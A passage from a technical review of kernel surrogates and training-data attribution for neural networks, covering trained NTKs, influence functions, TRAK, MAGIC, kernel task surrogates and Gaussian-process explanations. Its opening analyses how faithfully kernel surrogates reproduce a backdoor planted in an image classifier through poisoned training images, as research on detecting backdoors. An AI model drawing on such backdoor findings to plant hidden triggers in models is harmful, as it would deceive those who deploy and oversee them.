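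Fidelity fell on the poisoned images for every kernel except the projected pseudo kernel, for which it rose from 0.554 to 0.665. Choosing the trace kernel for its high score on clean data would not have given the most faithful surrogate for the poisoned images.

The last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 81 points below the network's on these images. "Accuracy" here must mean agreement with the attacker's label, because the network classified nearly all of them as deer and could not otherwise have scored so much higher. The surrogate therefore failed to reproduce the backdoor on most of the images, although it was only 3.5 points less accurate than the network on clean ones.

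The last layer must contain the necessary information, because the network computes its logits as weighted sums of those activations. The failure must therefore come from the cosine normalisation, which discards the length of the activation vector, or from the fitted weights. Detecting poisoned images, however, may require information that the last layer lacks, because the network can classify a poisoned image as a deer without keeping it distinct from real deer in that layer. Engel and colleagues suggest that training removes most of the variation within a class by that point, while gradients from the whole network preserve more of it.

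They also trained small networks to tell sevens from ones, built support vector machines from the networks' full empirical NTKs, and searched for slight changes to the images that would make each model misclassify them. The kernel machines were much more vulnerable than the networks, and their error rates did not follow the networks' as the permitted changes grew. A surrogate that is faithful on ordinary images may therefore be a poor guide to the network's robustness.

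### Other tasks and larger datasets

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, tested trained kernels on regression. They used a network that takes only a material's chemical composition and predicts the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. They fitted kernel ridge regression to the same task twice, once with the network's kernel before training and once with its kernel after training.

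| Predictor | Mean absolute error (K) | Root mean squared error (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Kernel after training | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Kernel before training | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The tenfold difference between the two kernels shows that nearly all of the useful structure came from training, not the architecture. But each error compares a predictor only with the measured temperatures. Based on these figures alone, the root-mean-square difference between the network and its trained kernel could be anywhere from 0.4 to 14.8 K.

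The trained kernel also placed CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ close together, although they share no elements. Physicists group them as heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they had a very large mass, and the training data did not include this property. But Kaplan and colleagues recognised the connection after looking through the neighbours, and they don't report how often such connections would appear by chance. They also found that compounds at almost zero distance from each other could differ by about 20 K in transition temperature, so a material's nearest neighbours alone do not explain its predicted value.

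*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) reports a similar contrast in particle physics, in reconstructing a function that describes the quarks inside a proton. A GP that used a network's kernel at random initialisation substantially underestimated the function's peak, and its uncertainty was far too small. With the trained kernel, the uncertainty was realistic or slightly too large.

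Fine-tuned language models may need no after-training kernel at all, because their weights already contain useful features when fine-tuning begins. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied fine-tuning with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared distance from the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$. For squared loss and a sufficiently smooth network, they proved that after training time $t$

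$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert \le B\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $B$ depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. The parameters therefore never move further than $B/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. If they stay close enough, kernel regression with the pretrained network's kernel approximates the fine-tuned model, and one can compute that kernel before any fine-tuning takes place.

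The guarantee is weaker for the outputs than for the parameters. The bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation keeps growing with training time, so it is of little use for long runs. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its approximation but can prevent it from learning the task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that earlier experiments without an explicit penalty found some cases of fine-tuning that the linear approximation did not describe.

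The main practical obstacle remains the size of the computation. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that a direct calculation for ResNet50 on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would take at least $4.2\times10^{19}$ operations and produce 1.69 trillion matrix entries. Random projection shortens the gradients but leaves the number of examples unchanged, so they reduced that too. Their method has three stages:

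1. Replace the training images with a much smaller set of synthetic images that produce similar activations inside the network.
2. Compute the gradients on the synthetic images and shorten them by random projection.
3. Combine the shortened gradients into an even smaller set of synthetic gradients, and fit kernel ridge regression to those.

The last stage works because the kernel is highly redundant. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 31 to 41 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in each class's kernel over 500 synthetic images. About 14% of the variation lay between groups of similar gradients, so keeping only representatives of each group would miss some of this structure. The method adds further synthetic gradients to cover it.

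This reduced computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000. With only five synthetic gradients, the surrogate classified 76% of test images correctly and chose the same class as the network on 78%. Mahowald and colleagues describe the approach as practical for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which are far smaller than ImageNet.

After compression, the surrogate's prediction is a sum over a handful of synthetic gradients, each a mixture of gradients from synthetic images, so the terms no longer correspond to individual training examples. A user can approximate the network's outputs with the surrogate, but cannot tell from it which real images an output depended on.

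## Tracing predictions to training data

A kernel surrogate divides its own output into contributions from individual training examples, but anyone who wants to correct a network needs to know how the network's output would change without some of those examples. Retraining without them measures this directly. Testing each of 50,000 examples this way takes 50,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effects with formulas and check the estimates against a smaller number of retrained networks.

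### Error times similarity

Three well-known methods score a training example by multiplying the network's error on that example by a kernel similarity between the example and the new input. They use different kernels, and their scores mean different things.

Yeh and colleagues introduced representer points in 2018, in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. With $h(x)$ again the last hidden layer's activations and $W$ the output weights, the logits are $Wh(x)$. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$, and that it has reached a point where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the logits, then

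$$\frac1N\sum_i g_i\,h(x_i)^\top + 2\lambda W = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wh(x) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_i g_i\,\big(h(x_i)\cdot h(x)\big).$$

These terms add up exactly to the network's own logits, whereas the contributions from a fitted gradient kernel add up to the surrogate's. With cross-entropy, an example raises the logit of its own class in proportion to one minus the probability the network gave that class, so examples the network fits confidently contribute little. If the original training had no such penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with one, using the network's output probabilities as targets.

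This formula needs no linear approximation because the logits are already linear in $W$. But it treats the hidden layers as fixed, although the training examples shaped them too. An example's score is its share of the logit, and it does not predict what would happen if the model were trained without that example.

Influence functions, a classic tool of robust statistics, do estimate that. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Suppose that the trained parameters minimise the summed loss $\sum_i L_i$, and increase the weight of example $i$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$. The new minimum must again have zero gradient. Expanding that condition to first order shows that the parameters move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.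 Deleting the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$. For a network with a single output $f$, the output with the example minus the output without it is therefore approximately

$$-\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_i = -g_i\,\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla f(x_i).$$

The right-hand side is again an error multiplied by a similarity, which here is an empirical NTK reweighted by the inverse Hessian. The approximation treats the loss as quadratic near the trained parameters and treats deleting a training example as a small change in that example's weight in the loss.

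Deleting a training point may not be a small change, even in a simple model. In the two-point example from the first section, deleting the point at $x = 0$ lowered the prediction by 0.873, but the influence function estimates a drop of only 0.081. The model already fits that point closely, so giving it slightly more weight would change little, but deleting it removes the only information nearby. The one-step Newton estimate corrects for this by dividing the influence function's value by one minus the point's leverage, which is the share of its fitted value that comes from its own target. Here the divisor is 0.092, which gives 0.873. The correction is exact for squared loss, which is also why Gaussian processes have a closed-form leave-one-out formula. With many similar training examples, each one's leverage is small and the correction matters less.

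Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, adapted the Newton estimate to deep networks by turning the network into a logistic regression:

1. Take the log-odds of the correct class, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the output. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression, however many classes there are.
2. Replace $f$ by its first-order expansion around the trained parameters. This gives a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients.
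3. Shorten the gradients by random projection. Write $\phi(x)$ for the shortened gradient at $x$ and $\Phi$ for the table of all the training gradients.
4. Score each training example by a simplified Newton estimate,

$$\tau_i(x) = (1-p_i)\,\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i).$$

5. Average over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and set the smallest scores to zero.

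The simplification in step 4 drops the leverage correction, which made little difference in the TRAK paper's experiments. Because TRAK averages over networks, its score describes how an example affects networks trained in this way on average, not how it affected one particular network. Two networks trained on the same data can still behave differently because of their random seeds, and the data cannot explain that difference.

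| Method | Similarity | Error term | What it approximates | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | $h(x)\cdot h(x_i)$ | $-g_i/(2\lambda N)$ | Nothing, but it takes the hidden layers as given | Share of the logit |
| Influence functions | $\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla f(x_i)$ | $-g_i$ | Loss as quadratic in the parameters | Effect of including the example |
| TRAK | $\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$ | $1-p_i$ | Output as linear in the parameters | Average effect over retrained networks |

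### Testing the scores by retraining

People often judge such scores by looking at the top-ranked training examples, but similar-looking images need not have influenced one another. Park and colleagues proposed a test based on prediction, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a test input $x$, it takes random training subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of equal size and computes

$$\text{LDS}(x) = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(x) \text{ and } f(x; S_j),$$

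where $f(x;S_j)$ is the average output at $x$ of networks retrained on $S_j$. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the two rankings of the subsets. A score of 1 means that the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data with five networks each, and averaged the result over 2,000 test inputs.

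The strongest competitor on this test is the datamodels method of Ilyas and colleagues (2022), which uses linear regression to predict the retrained outputs directly from which examples each subset contains. It works well but may take tens of thousands of training runs. TRAK scored about as well with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. The absolute scores were still modest, with TRAK reaching 0.355 on CIFAR-10 using 100 independently trained networks.

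Methods with similar LDS results can give different explanations. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with datamodel scores for individual examples was only 0.26 for TRAK and 0.03 for influence functions. Sums of scores over 25,000 examples can predict well even when many individual scores are inaccurate, so a good LDS doesn't justify much confidence in a short list of "most influential" images.

A more direct way to check the list is to delete the examples on it and retrain the model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short abstracts that contained facts, then retrained it without the abstracts that each method ranked highest for a set of questions the model had answered correctly. Removing the abstracts TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%, while removing those the benchmark listed as stating the facts lowered it by 12%. Yet TRAK had been much worse than an ordinary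 text search at finding the abstracts that stated the facts. Finding text that supports an answer is therefore a different task from finding the text that caused it, because a model may combine two abstracts that each give half of the answer, or learn from one with a similar sentence structure.

Influence functions did poorly on the LDS test with neural networks, although they work well for linear models. A deep network's loss is not convex. It has many separate low-error regions, and the Hessian describes only the neighbourhood of one of them. Fort and colleagues found that copies of a network end up in different regions if their data is shuffled differently from the start of training. Retraining from scratch on half the data can also lead to a different region, which an expansion around the original parameters doesn't cover. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, so practitioners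 usually add a constant to its diagonal or use a related matrix that has none. TRAK's linear expansion is local too, and averaging over networks only partly makes up for this.

### Random variation between training runs

Even a perfect method could not score 1 on this test, because each retrained output also depends on random starting weights and data order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the test averages $R$ networks per subset, a method whose true correlation with the expected output is $\rho$ will appear to have correlation

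$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimated $\lambda$ for an image classifier, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and another fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The other columns below are derived from these estimates and are approximate, because each $\lambda$ is a median over test inputs.

| Network and data | $\lambda$ | Variance due to randomness, one run per subset | Highest possible correlation, one run | Highest possible correlation, five runs |
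|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, when two networks trained on different halves of the data disagree about an image, most of the difference usually comes from chance rather than the data. The language models vary less, probably because they start from the same pretrained weights. Noise accounts for only part of TRAK's modest result, since dividing 0.355 by 0.77 gives about 0.46, which is still far from 1.

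Training at least twice on each subset makes it possible to estimate the random variance and subtract it. Vary and colleagues used this method to reproduce the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that arises when the test uses few subsets. With the correction, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 without it.

Another way to deal with randomness is to hold it fixed. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats one complete training run as a function of the weight on each example and computes the exact gradient of the final output by working backwards through every training step. It has by far the highest scores of 2025 and 2026. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three less demanding methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, using 400 retrained models.

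| Method | How much of the training run it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments, each treated as having constant gradients and curvature | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final parameters, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final parameters, with an approximate Hessian and shortened gradients | 0.184 |

If the retrained models had used fresh random seeds, and $\lambda$ had been near 0.39, no method could have had a correlation above about 0.85 with single runs. MAGIC's result therefore almost certainly depends on repeating the original run's random choices. This makes MAGIC suitable for explaining one particular network, where the question is what that run would have produced with different data, but less useful for predicting what a new run would do. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. For example, Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464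 for EK-FAC on a similar task by averaging over ten models.

MAGIC requires control of the training run and has to work backwards through it again for each new output it explains. If a model's developer released only the final weights, users can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning of the model. The method works on fairly large models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

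### Effects that do not add up

All of these methods predict a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. MAGIC's score shows that this can be almost exactly right for a short fine-tuning run, but it can also fail completely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair method must give them equal scores. Adding these scores predicts the same output for any two groups, but groups 1 and 3 together produce 1, while groups 1 and 2 produce 0.

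Redundant examples cause a similar problem, and a Gaussian process can take them into account. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) build a GP surrogate from a network's gradients. They score a subset of the training data by how much removing it raises the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If we add a second copy of the point at $x = 0$ to the two-point example, removing one copy raises the entropy of the function value at 0.5 by 0.07, and removing both raises it by 0.71, about five times the sum of the two separate effects. They also show that the score agrees with classical influence scores for single examples.

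The score measures how much the data reduce uncertainty, not whether they raise or lower the prediction. When the GP's settings are fixed, its variance doesn't depend on the targets, so a mislabelled example gets the same score as it would with the correct label.

### A surrogate whose input is the training set

Another option is to model the effect of the training set directly, without assuming that effects add up. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, do this for training data divided into $K$ tasks. A vector $s$ of zeros and ones marks which tasks a training run includes, and $F(s)$ is the resulting loss on a test task. The surrogate, called KernelSM, is a kernel ridge regression that predicts $F(s)$ from $s$ with a squared exponential kernel,

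$$k(s,s') = \exp\left(-\gamma\lVert s-s'\rVert^2\right).$$

For vectors of zeros and ones, the squared distance is the number of tasks in one training set but not the other. The surrogate therefore predicts the loss for a new training set mainly from the losses observed for sets that differ from it by only a few tasks.

The usual alternative is a linear surrogate, $\alpha + \beta\cdot s$, which is the same idea as a datamodel. Zhang and colleagues derived how it relates to influence functions. If each sampled training set includes each task with probability $p$, and third-order effects are small, then

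$$\beta \approx \nabla F + (p-1)\,H_s\mathbf{1} + \frac{1-2p}{2}\operatorname{diag}(H_s),$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H_s$ are taken with respect to the task weights, with all tasks included, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Influence functions estimate $\nabla F$ alone. The two methods therefore agree when tasks hardly interact. Otherwise, the linear surrogate describes a task's typical effect in the smaller training sets that it was fitted to, which can differ from its effect in the full one.

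The case with little interaction was tested by retraining a logistic regression on 455 breast cancer records, leaving out one record at a time. The linear surrogate's coefficients had a correlation of 0.98 with the true leave-one-out effects, and influence functions had 0.97. This model is convex and nearly linear in the relevant sense, so these figures show how well the methods can do under ideal conditions, not on a deep network.

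The opposite extreme is an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern. Suppose that adding task A or task B alone to a training set raises the test loss by 1, but adding both leaves it unchanged, perhaps because each corrects a bias that the other introduces. An additive surrogate's predictions for "neither" and "both" must have the same sum as its predictions for "A only" and "B only". The true sums are 0 and 2, so its best fit predicts 0.5 everywhere and gives both tasks a score of zero. The kernel columns below use $\gamma = \log 2$, which halves the similarity for each task that differs.

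| Tasks added | True change in loss | Additive surrogate | Kernel, no penalty | Kernel, penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |

With both tasks present, deleting either one raises the loss by 1. The kernel surrogate with the penalty estimates an increase of 0.71, and the additive surrogate estimates zero.

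However, the kernel surrogate captures the interaction only because it was fitted to all four cases. Without the last row, the unpenalised kernel predicts a change of 1 for "both", but the true change is 0. A kernel can represent any interaction between tasks, but it needs data to learn which ones exist.

Each data point would normally require a training run, and Zhang and colleagues replace most of these runs with a linear approximation. They compute the network's outputs and gradients once, at its starting or pretrained parameters. For each sampled set of tasks, they then fit a small linear model to the shortened gradients and use its test loss in place of $F(s)$. They give the error as less than 2% in their abstract, but as 2.4% for modular arithmetic in their table, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The other three settings had errors of 0.4% to 1.0%. These percentages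 are relative to the size of the network's output. The surrogate has to learn differences between training sets, so an error of 1% is substantial if those differences are only a few percent of the output.

They tested KernelSM on a small transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97, on the language model Qwen3-8B, and on a simulated robot learning ten manipulation tasks. The table gives LDS results computed from the surrogates' predictions instead of summed scores.

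| Method | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | Qwen3-8B, film reviews | Qwen3-8B, coin flips | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| TRAK | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| KernelSM | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The abstract reports that the kernel surrogate's correlation with leave-one-out results is 25% higher than that of existing methods. That 25% matches the average relative gain over the linear surrogate in this table, but the table covers retraining on random subsets, not leaving out one task. The gains range from 5% on the robot tasks to 67% on modular addition, where KernelSM's score also varied most between runs (standard deviation 0.12). Without modular addition, the average gain is about 15%. For the arithmetic and robot tasks, the researchers sampled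 50 training sets and fitted the surrogate to 40. That left only ten for testing, and a rank correlation over ten points is very imprecise.

In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the "tasks" are 50 worked examples for use in the model's prompt, not training data. Each prompt contains four of them followed by a question, and the surrogate predicts the model's loss on that question. KernelSM improved on the linear surrogate by 12% for judging film reviews and 26% for working out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. The researchers fitted KernelSM to 80 prompts, each containing six pairs of examples. These covered at most 480 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so the surrogate must have inferred the effects of the rest from similar prompts. When the researchers used the surrogates to choose the best four examples, the loss on film reviews was 0.16 with KernelSM and 0.20 with the linear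 surrogate, and the loss on coin flips was 0.02 and 0.05, respectively. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

KernelSM ranks individual examples by averaging its predictions over all sampled sets that contain each one. This discards much of what the kernel learned. In the XOR case, the average change is 0.5 both for sets that contain A and for sets that don't, so A again appears to have no effect.

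The best evidence for the kernel surrogate comes from an experiment on curvature. During ordinary training on the modular quadratic task, the loss curved more and more sharply around the current parameters, and the linear surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01. Its LDS stayed roughly steady under two training methods that favour flatter regions. The kernel surrogate continued to fit well under all three methods.

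### Removing part of an example

An example can combine several kinds of data, called modalities, such as a satellite image of a road and a table of its traffic figures. The image may add nothing for one road and be essential for another. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) extends the kernel surrogate to such examples. Its method, SKS, replaces the vector $s$ with a table $S$ that has a row for each modality and a column for each example. An entry of 1 means that the training set keeps that modality of that example.

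The kernel multiplies two kinds of similarity. One falls by a factor $e^{-\gamma_1}$ for each example that is present in only one of the two training sets. The other falls by $e^{-\gamma_2}$ for each modality that differs within an example present in both. This treats losing a whole example differently from losing part of it. Such a product is not automatically a valid kernel, because the second factor applies only to shared examples. For two modalities, Zhang and colleagues proved that it is valid if $\gamma_2 > 0$ and

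$$\gamma_1 \ge \tfrac12\log\frac{3-e^{-\gamma_2}}{1+e^{-\gamma_2}}.$$

The right-hand side never exceeds 0.55, so any larger $\gamma_1$ is safe.

SKS scores a modality by predicting the loss with and without it while keeping the rest of the training set fixed. Unlike KernelSM's averages, this score can reflect interactions between modalities. In the XOR case, it would show that removing A is harmful when B is present.

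On traffic accident prediction in six US states, SKS had LDS scores between 0.57 and 0.70, compared with 0.24 to 0.58 for the linear surrogate. On six other benchmarks, which combine text, sound, images and tables, SKS scored between 0.43 and 0.73. The paper summarises this as a 57.8% higher correlation than existing methods, but averaging relative gains gives great weight to cases where the competitors scored low. In Montana, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.57, a gain of 138%. Without Montana, the average gain on the traffic data falls from 50% to 33%. Most of the improvement seems to come from using a nonlinear kernel at all, since on three of the states SKS scored only 9.6% higher than a surrogate that treated the whole table as one long vector.

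Zhang and colleagues used the scores to select training data, keeping all the tabular data but only the 20% of images that each method ranked highest. On the traffic data, networks trained on SKS's selection were on average 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the best competing selection. The method is described in terms of single examples, but fitting it to single examples was too noisy and took too much computation, so the researchers grouped the training data into 25 clusters and fitted the surrogate to 100 combinations of them. The experiments therefore show only that it can predict the effects of clusters, not of individual images.

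## Fitting a Gaussian process to a network's outputs

The surrogates described so far require a network's gradients, its training data or control over its training. A Gaussian process fitted only to the network's outputs requires none of these, so it also works for networks that outsiders can query but not inspect. Researchers either fit one kernel to a whole family of networks to learn what sort of functions the family produces, or fit a small model around a single input to learn which features affected one prediction.

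### One kernel for a family of networks

For Li and colleagues, a family is a set of networks that share an architecture and a training procedure but differ in their random starting weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a network and a dataset, and train the network on part of the data.
2. Record the network's predictions $g_j$ at held-out inputs $X_j$.
3. Repeat for many networks and datasets, then find the one set of kernel settings $\theta$ that maximises the joint log marginal likelihood, $\sum_j \log p(g_j \mid X_j, \theta)$.
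4. Read the settings.

The targets in step 3 are the networks' predictions, not the true labels. If all the networks share the same $N$ held-out inputs and the kernel could take any form, the best Gram matrix would be the average of $g_jg_j^\top$ over the networks. The fitted kernel is therefore a smoothed estimate of how the family's outputs vary together. For untrained networks, infinite-width theory derives the same covariance, but here the estimate comes from networks of ordinary size. The smoothing is necessary because 50 networks evaluated at 200 inputs give an average matrix with at most 50 non-zero eigenvalues, which doesn't determine the covariance at those inputs, let alone at new ones.

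What the settings can reveal depends on the kernel. For data with several input features, Li and colleagues used the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \theta_0\left(1 + \sqrt5\,r + \tfrac53r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_d\frac{(x_d-x_d')^2}{\ell_d^2}.$$

It resembles the squared exponential, but its functions are only twice differentiable and so can be rougher. Each feature has its own lengthscale $\ell_d$.

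For functions of a single variable they used the spectral mixture kernel, which depends only on the distance $\tau$ between two inputs:

$$k(\tau) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q}w_q\cos(2\pi\mu_q\tau)\,e^{-2\pi^2v_q\tau^2}.$$

Each of the $Q$ components has a frequency $\mu_q$, a weight $w_q$ and a spread $v_q$ that controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With one component of frequency 5 and $w = v = 1$, function values at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of −0.82, because the inputs are half a period apart, and values at inputs 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.45. The weights and frequencies together describe which frequencies the functions contain.

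As a first check, Li and colleagues fitted this kernel to untrained networks and drew random functions from the resulting GP. The draws reproduced the regular waves in the outputs of networks with a sine nonlinearity. The outputs of ReLU networks rise or fall to a sharp corner. The draws for these networks reproduced the rise and fall but not the corner, because this kernel is too smooth to produce one.

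### What the settings revealed

Two of the four main studies reproduced known behaviour. In one, 20 ReLU networks with six hidden layers learned sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Kernels fitted to the networks' outputs early in training contained only low frequencies, and those fitted later also contained high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues had earlier found the same bias towards low frequencies by taking Fourier transforms of network outputs.

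The other study looked at untrained networks with between 16 and 512 layers. In very deep networks, the fitted correlation dropped sharply towards zero with distance, so even neighbouring inputs produced almost unrelated outputs. This happened at 256 layers for ReLU networks and at 512 for sine networks. Since researchers already had good evidence for both effects, these studies mainly show that the fitted settings can be trusted in simple cases.

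The third study used the GP's closed-form leave-one-out formula as a substitute for retraining the networks. Write $P$ for the inverse of the Gram matrix, with any noise variance included on its diagonal. The joint density of the targets is proportional to $\exp(-\frac12y^\top Py)$. As a function of $y_i$ alone, with the other targets fixed, this is a Gaussian with mean and variance

$$\mu_i = y_i - \frac{[Py]_i}{P_{ii}}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{P_{ii}}.$$

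These are the mean and variance of the GP's prediction for point $i$ from all the other points. In the two-point example from the first section, $P_{11} = 0.923$ and $[Py]_1 = 1.037$, so the formulas give a mean of −0.123 and a variance of 1.083 for the point at $x = 0$. Deleting that point and predicting it from the other one gives the same numbers. A single matrix inversion is enough to get the mean and variance for every point.

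Li and colleagues trained ten networks on a one-dimensional function that varies quickly on the left and slowly on the right, and fitted a spectral mixture kernel to the networks' predictions. They scored each training point by $-\log p(y_i \mid \text{the other points})$, which is high when the other points predict $y_i$ badly. The score correlated positively with how far the networks' prediction at that point moved when they were retrained without it. The outliers were always the leftmost training points. The GP overestimated their influence, as the formula is known to do at the edge of the data. The score measures only a point's effect on the prediction at its own location. Somebody tracing an error usually wants to know its effect on other predictions, which the attribution methods in the previous section estimate.

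In the fourth study, Li and colleagues tried to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. They compared two Matérn kernels, one fitted to the training data and one to the networks' predictions on validation inputs. If a feature has a short lengthscale in the data but a long one in the predictions, it affects the target but has little effect on the networks' outputs. They measured agreement between the kernels by the correlation between their lengthscales.

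Across standard regression datasets, better agreement went with a smaller gap. The Pearson correlation between the two ranged from −0.53 to −0.86, depending on the nonlinearity and the length of training, and it stayed negative when any one dataset was left out. But this compares datasets, and a practitioner usually has one dataset and wants to choose a network for it. A larger experiment tested the relationship within each dataset, using 32 network designs varying in nonlinearity, depth, width and learning rate. The relationship had the expected sign on five of seven datasets.

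That is weak evidence by itself, since seven coin tosses would give at least five heads 23% of the time. Li and colleagues offer an explanation for each exception. On the pendulum dataset, tanh networks caused the reversal, and the Matérn kernel may describe such networks poorly. On the protein dataset, GPs fit badly in general, even when other researchers had fitted them to all the data. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean a user would need to check how well the GP fits before trusting its lengthscales.

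A team with labelled validation data could also estimate the test error without a surrogate. The lengthscales add information about which features the networks treat differently from the data. The networks' kernel requires only unlabelled inputs.

All four studies used feed-forward networks on regression tasks, and no dataset in the generalisation study had more than 2,000 examples. Larger studies would need approximate GPs and many more training runs. The fitted kernel describes the family of networks as a whole, so it cannot explain why one network made a particular prediction.

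### Surrogates around one input

To explain a single prediction, a local surrogate imitates the network only near the input in question, $x_0$. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It creates $N$ altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and queries the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the answers, giving each perturbation $z$ a weight $\pi(z)$ that falls with its distance from $x_0$. The importance of each feature is its coefficient in

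$$\hat\phi = (Z^\top WZ + I)^{-1}Z^\top Wy,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the perturbations, $W$ has their weights on its diagonal and $y$ lists the network's answers.

Because the perturbations are random, a second run can give different importances. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, therefore made the linear model Bayesian:

$$y = \phi\cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right), \qquad \phi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

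The posterior mean of $\phi$ equals LIME's $\hat\phi$, and its posterior covariance is $\sigma^2V$, with $V = (Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1}$. This version, BayesLIME, reports each importance with a 95% credible interval. For one defendant in a dataset on reoffending, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped too much to show which feature mattered most, but those from 2,000 clearly showed that it was the defendant's sex.

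The model also predicts how many more queries a narrower interval would take. After $S$ initial perturbations with weighted squared error $s^2$ and average weight $\bar\pi$, a 95% interval that extends a distance $D$ either side of the estimate needs about

$$\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(D/1.96)^2} - S$$

further queries. Halving the interval therefore takes about four times as many queries in total.

Both methods can be written as Gaussian process (GP) regression. If the coefficients $\phi$ have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\sigma^2$, then $\phi\cdot z$ is a GP with the linear kernel $\sigma^2\,z\cdot z'$, and LIME's estimate is its posterior mean. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) replaces the linear kernel with a Matérn kernel that has a separate lengthscale for each feature. Its method, UnRAvEL, treats features with short lengthscales as important. UnRAvEL can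 detect curvature that a linear model misses, but a lengthscale is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

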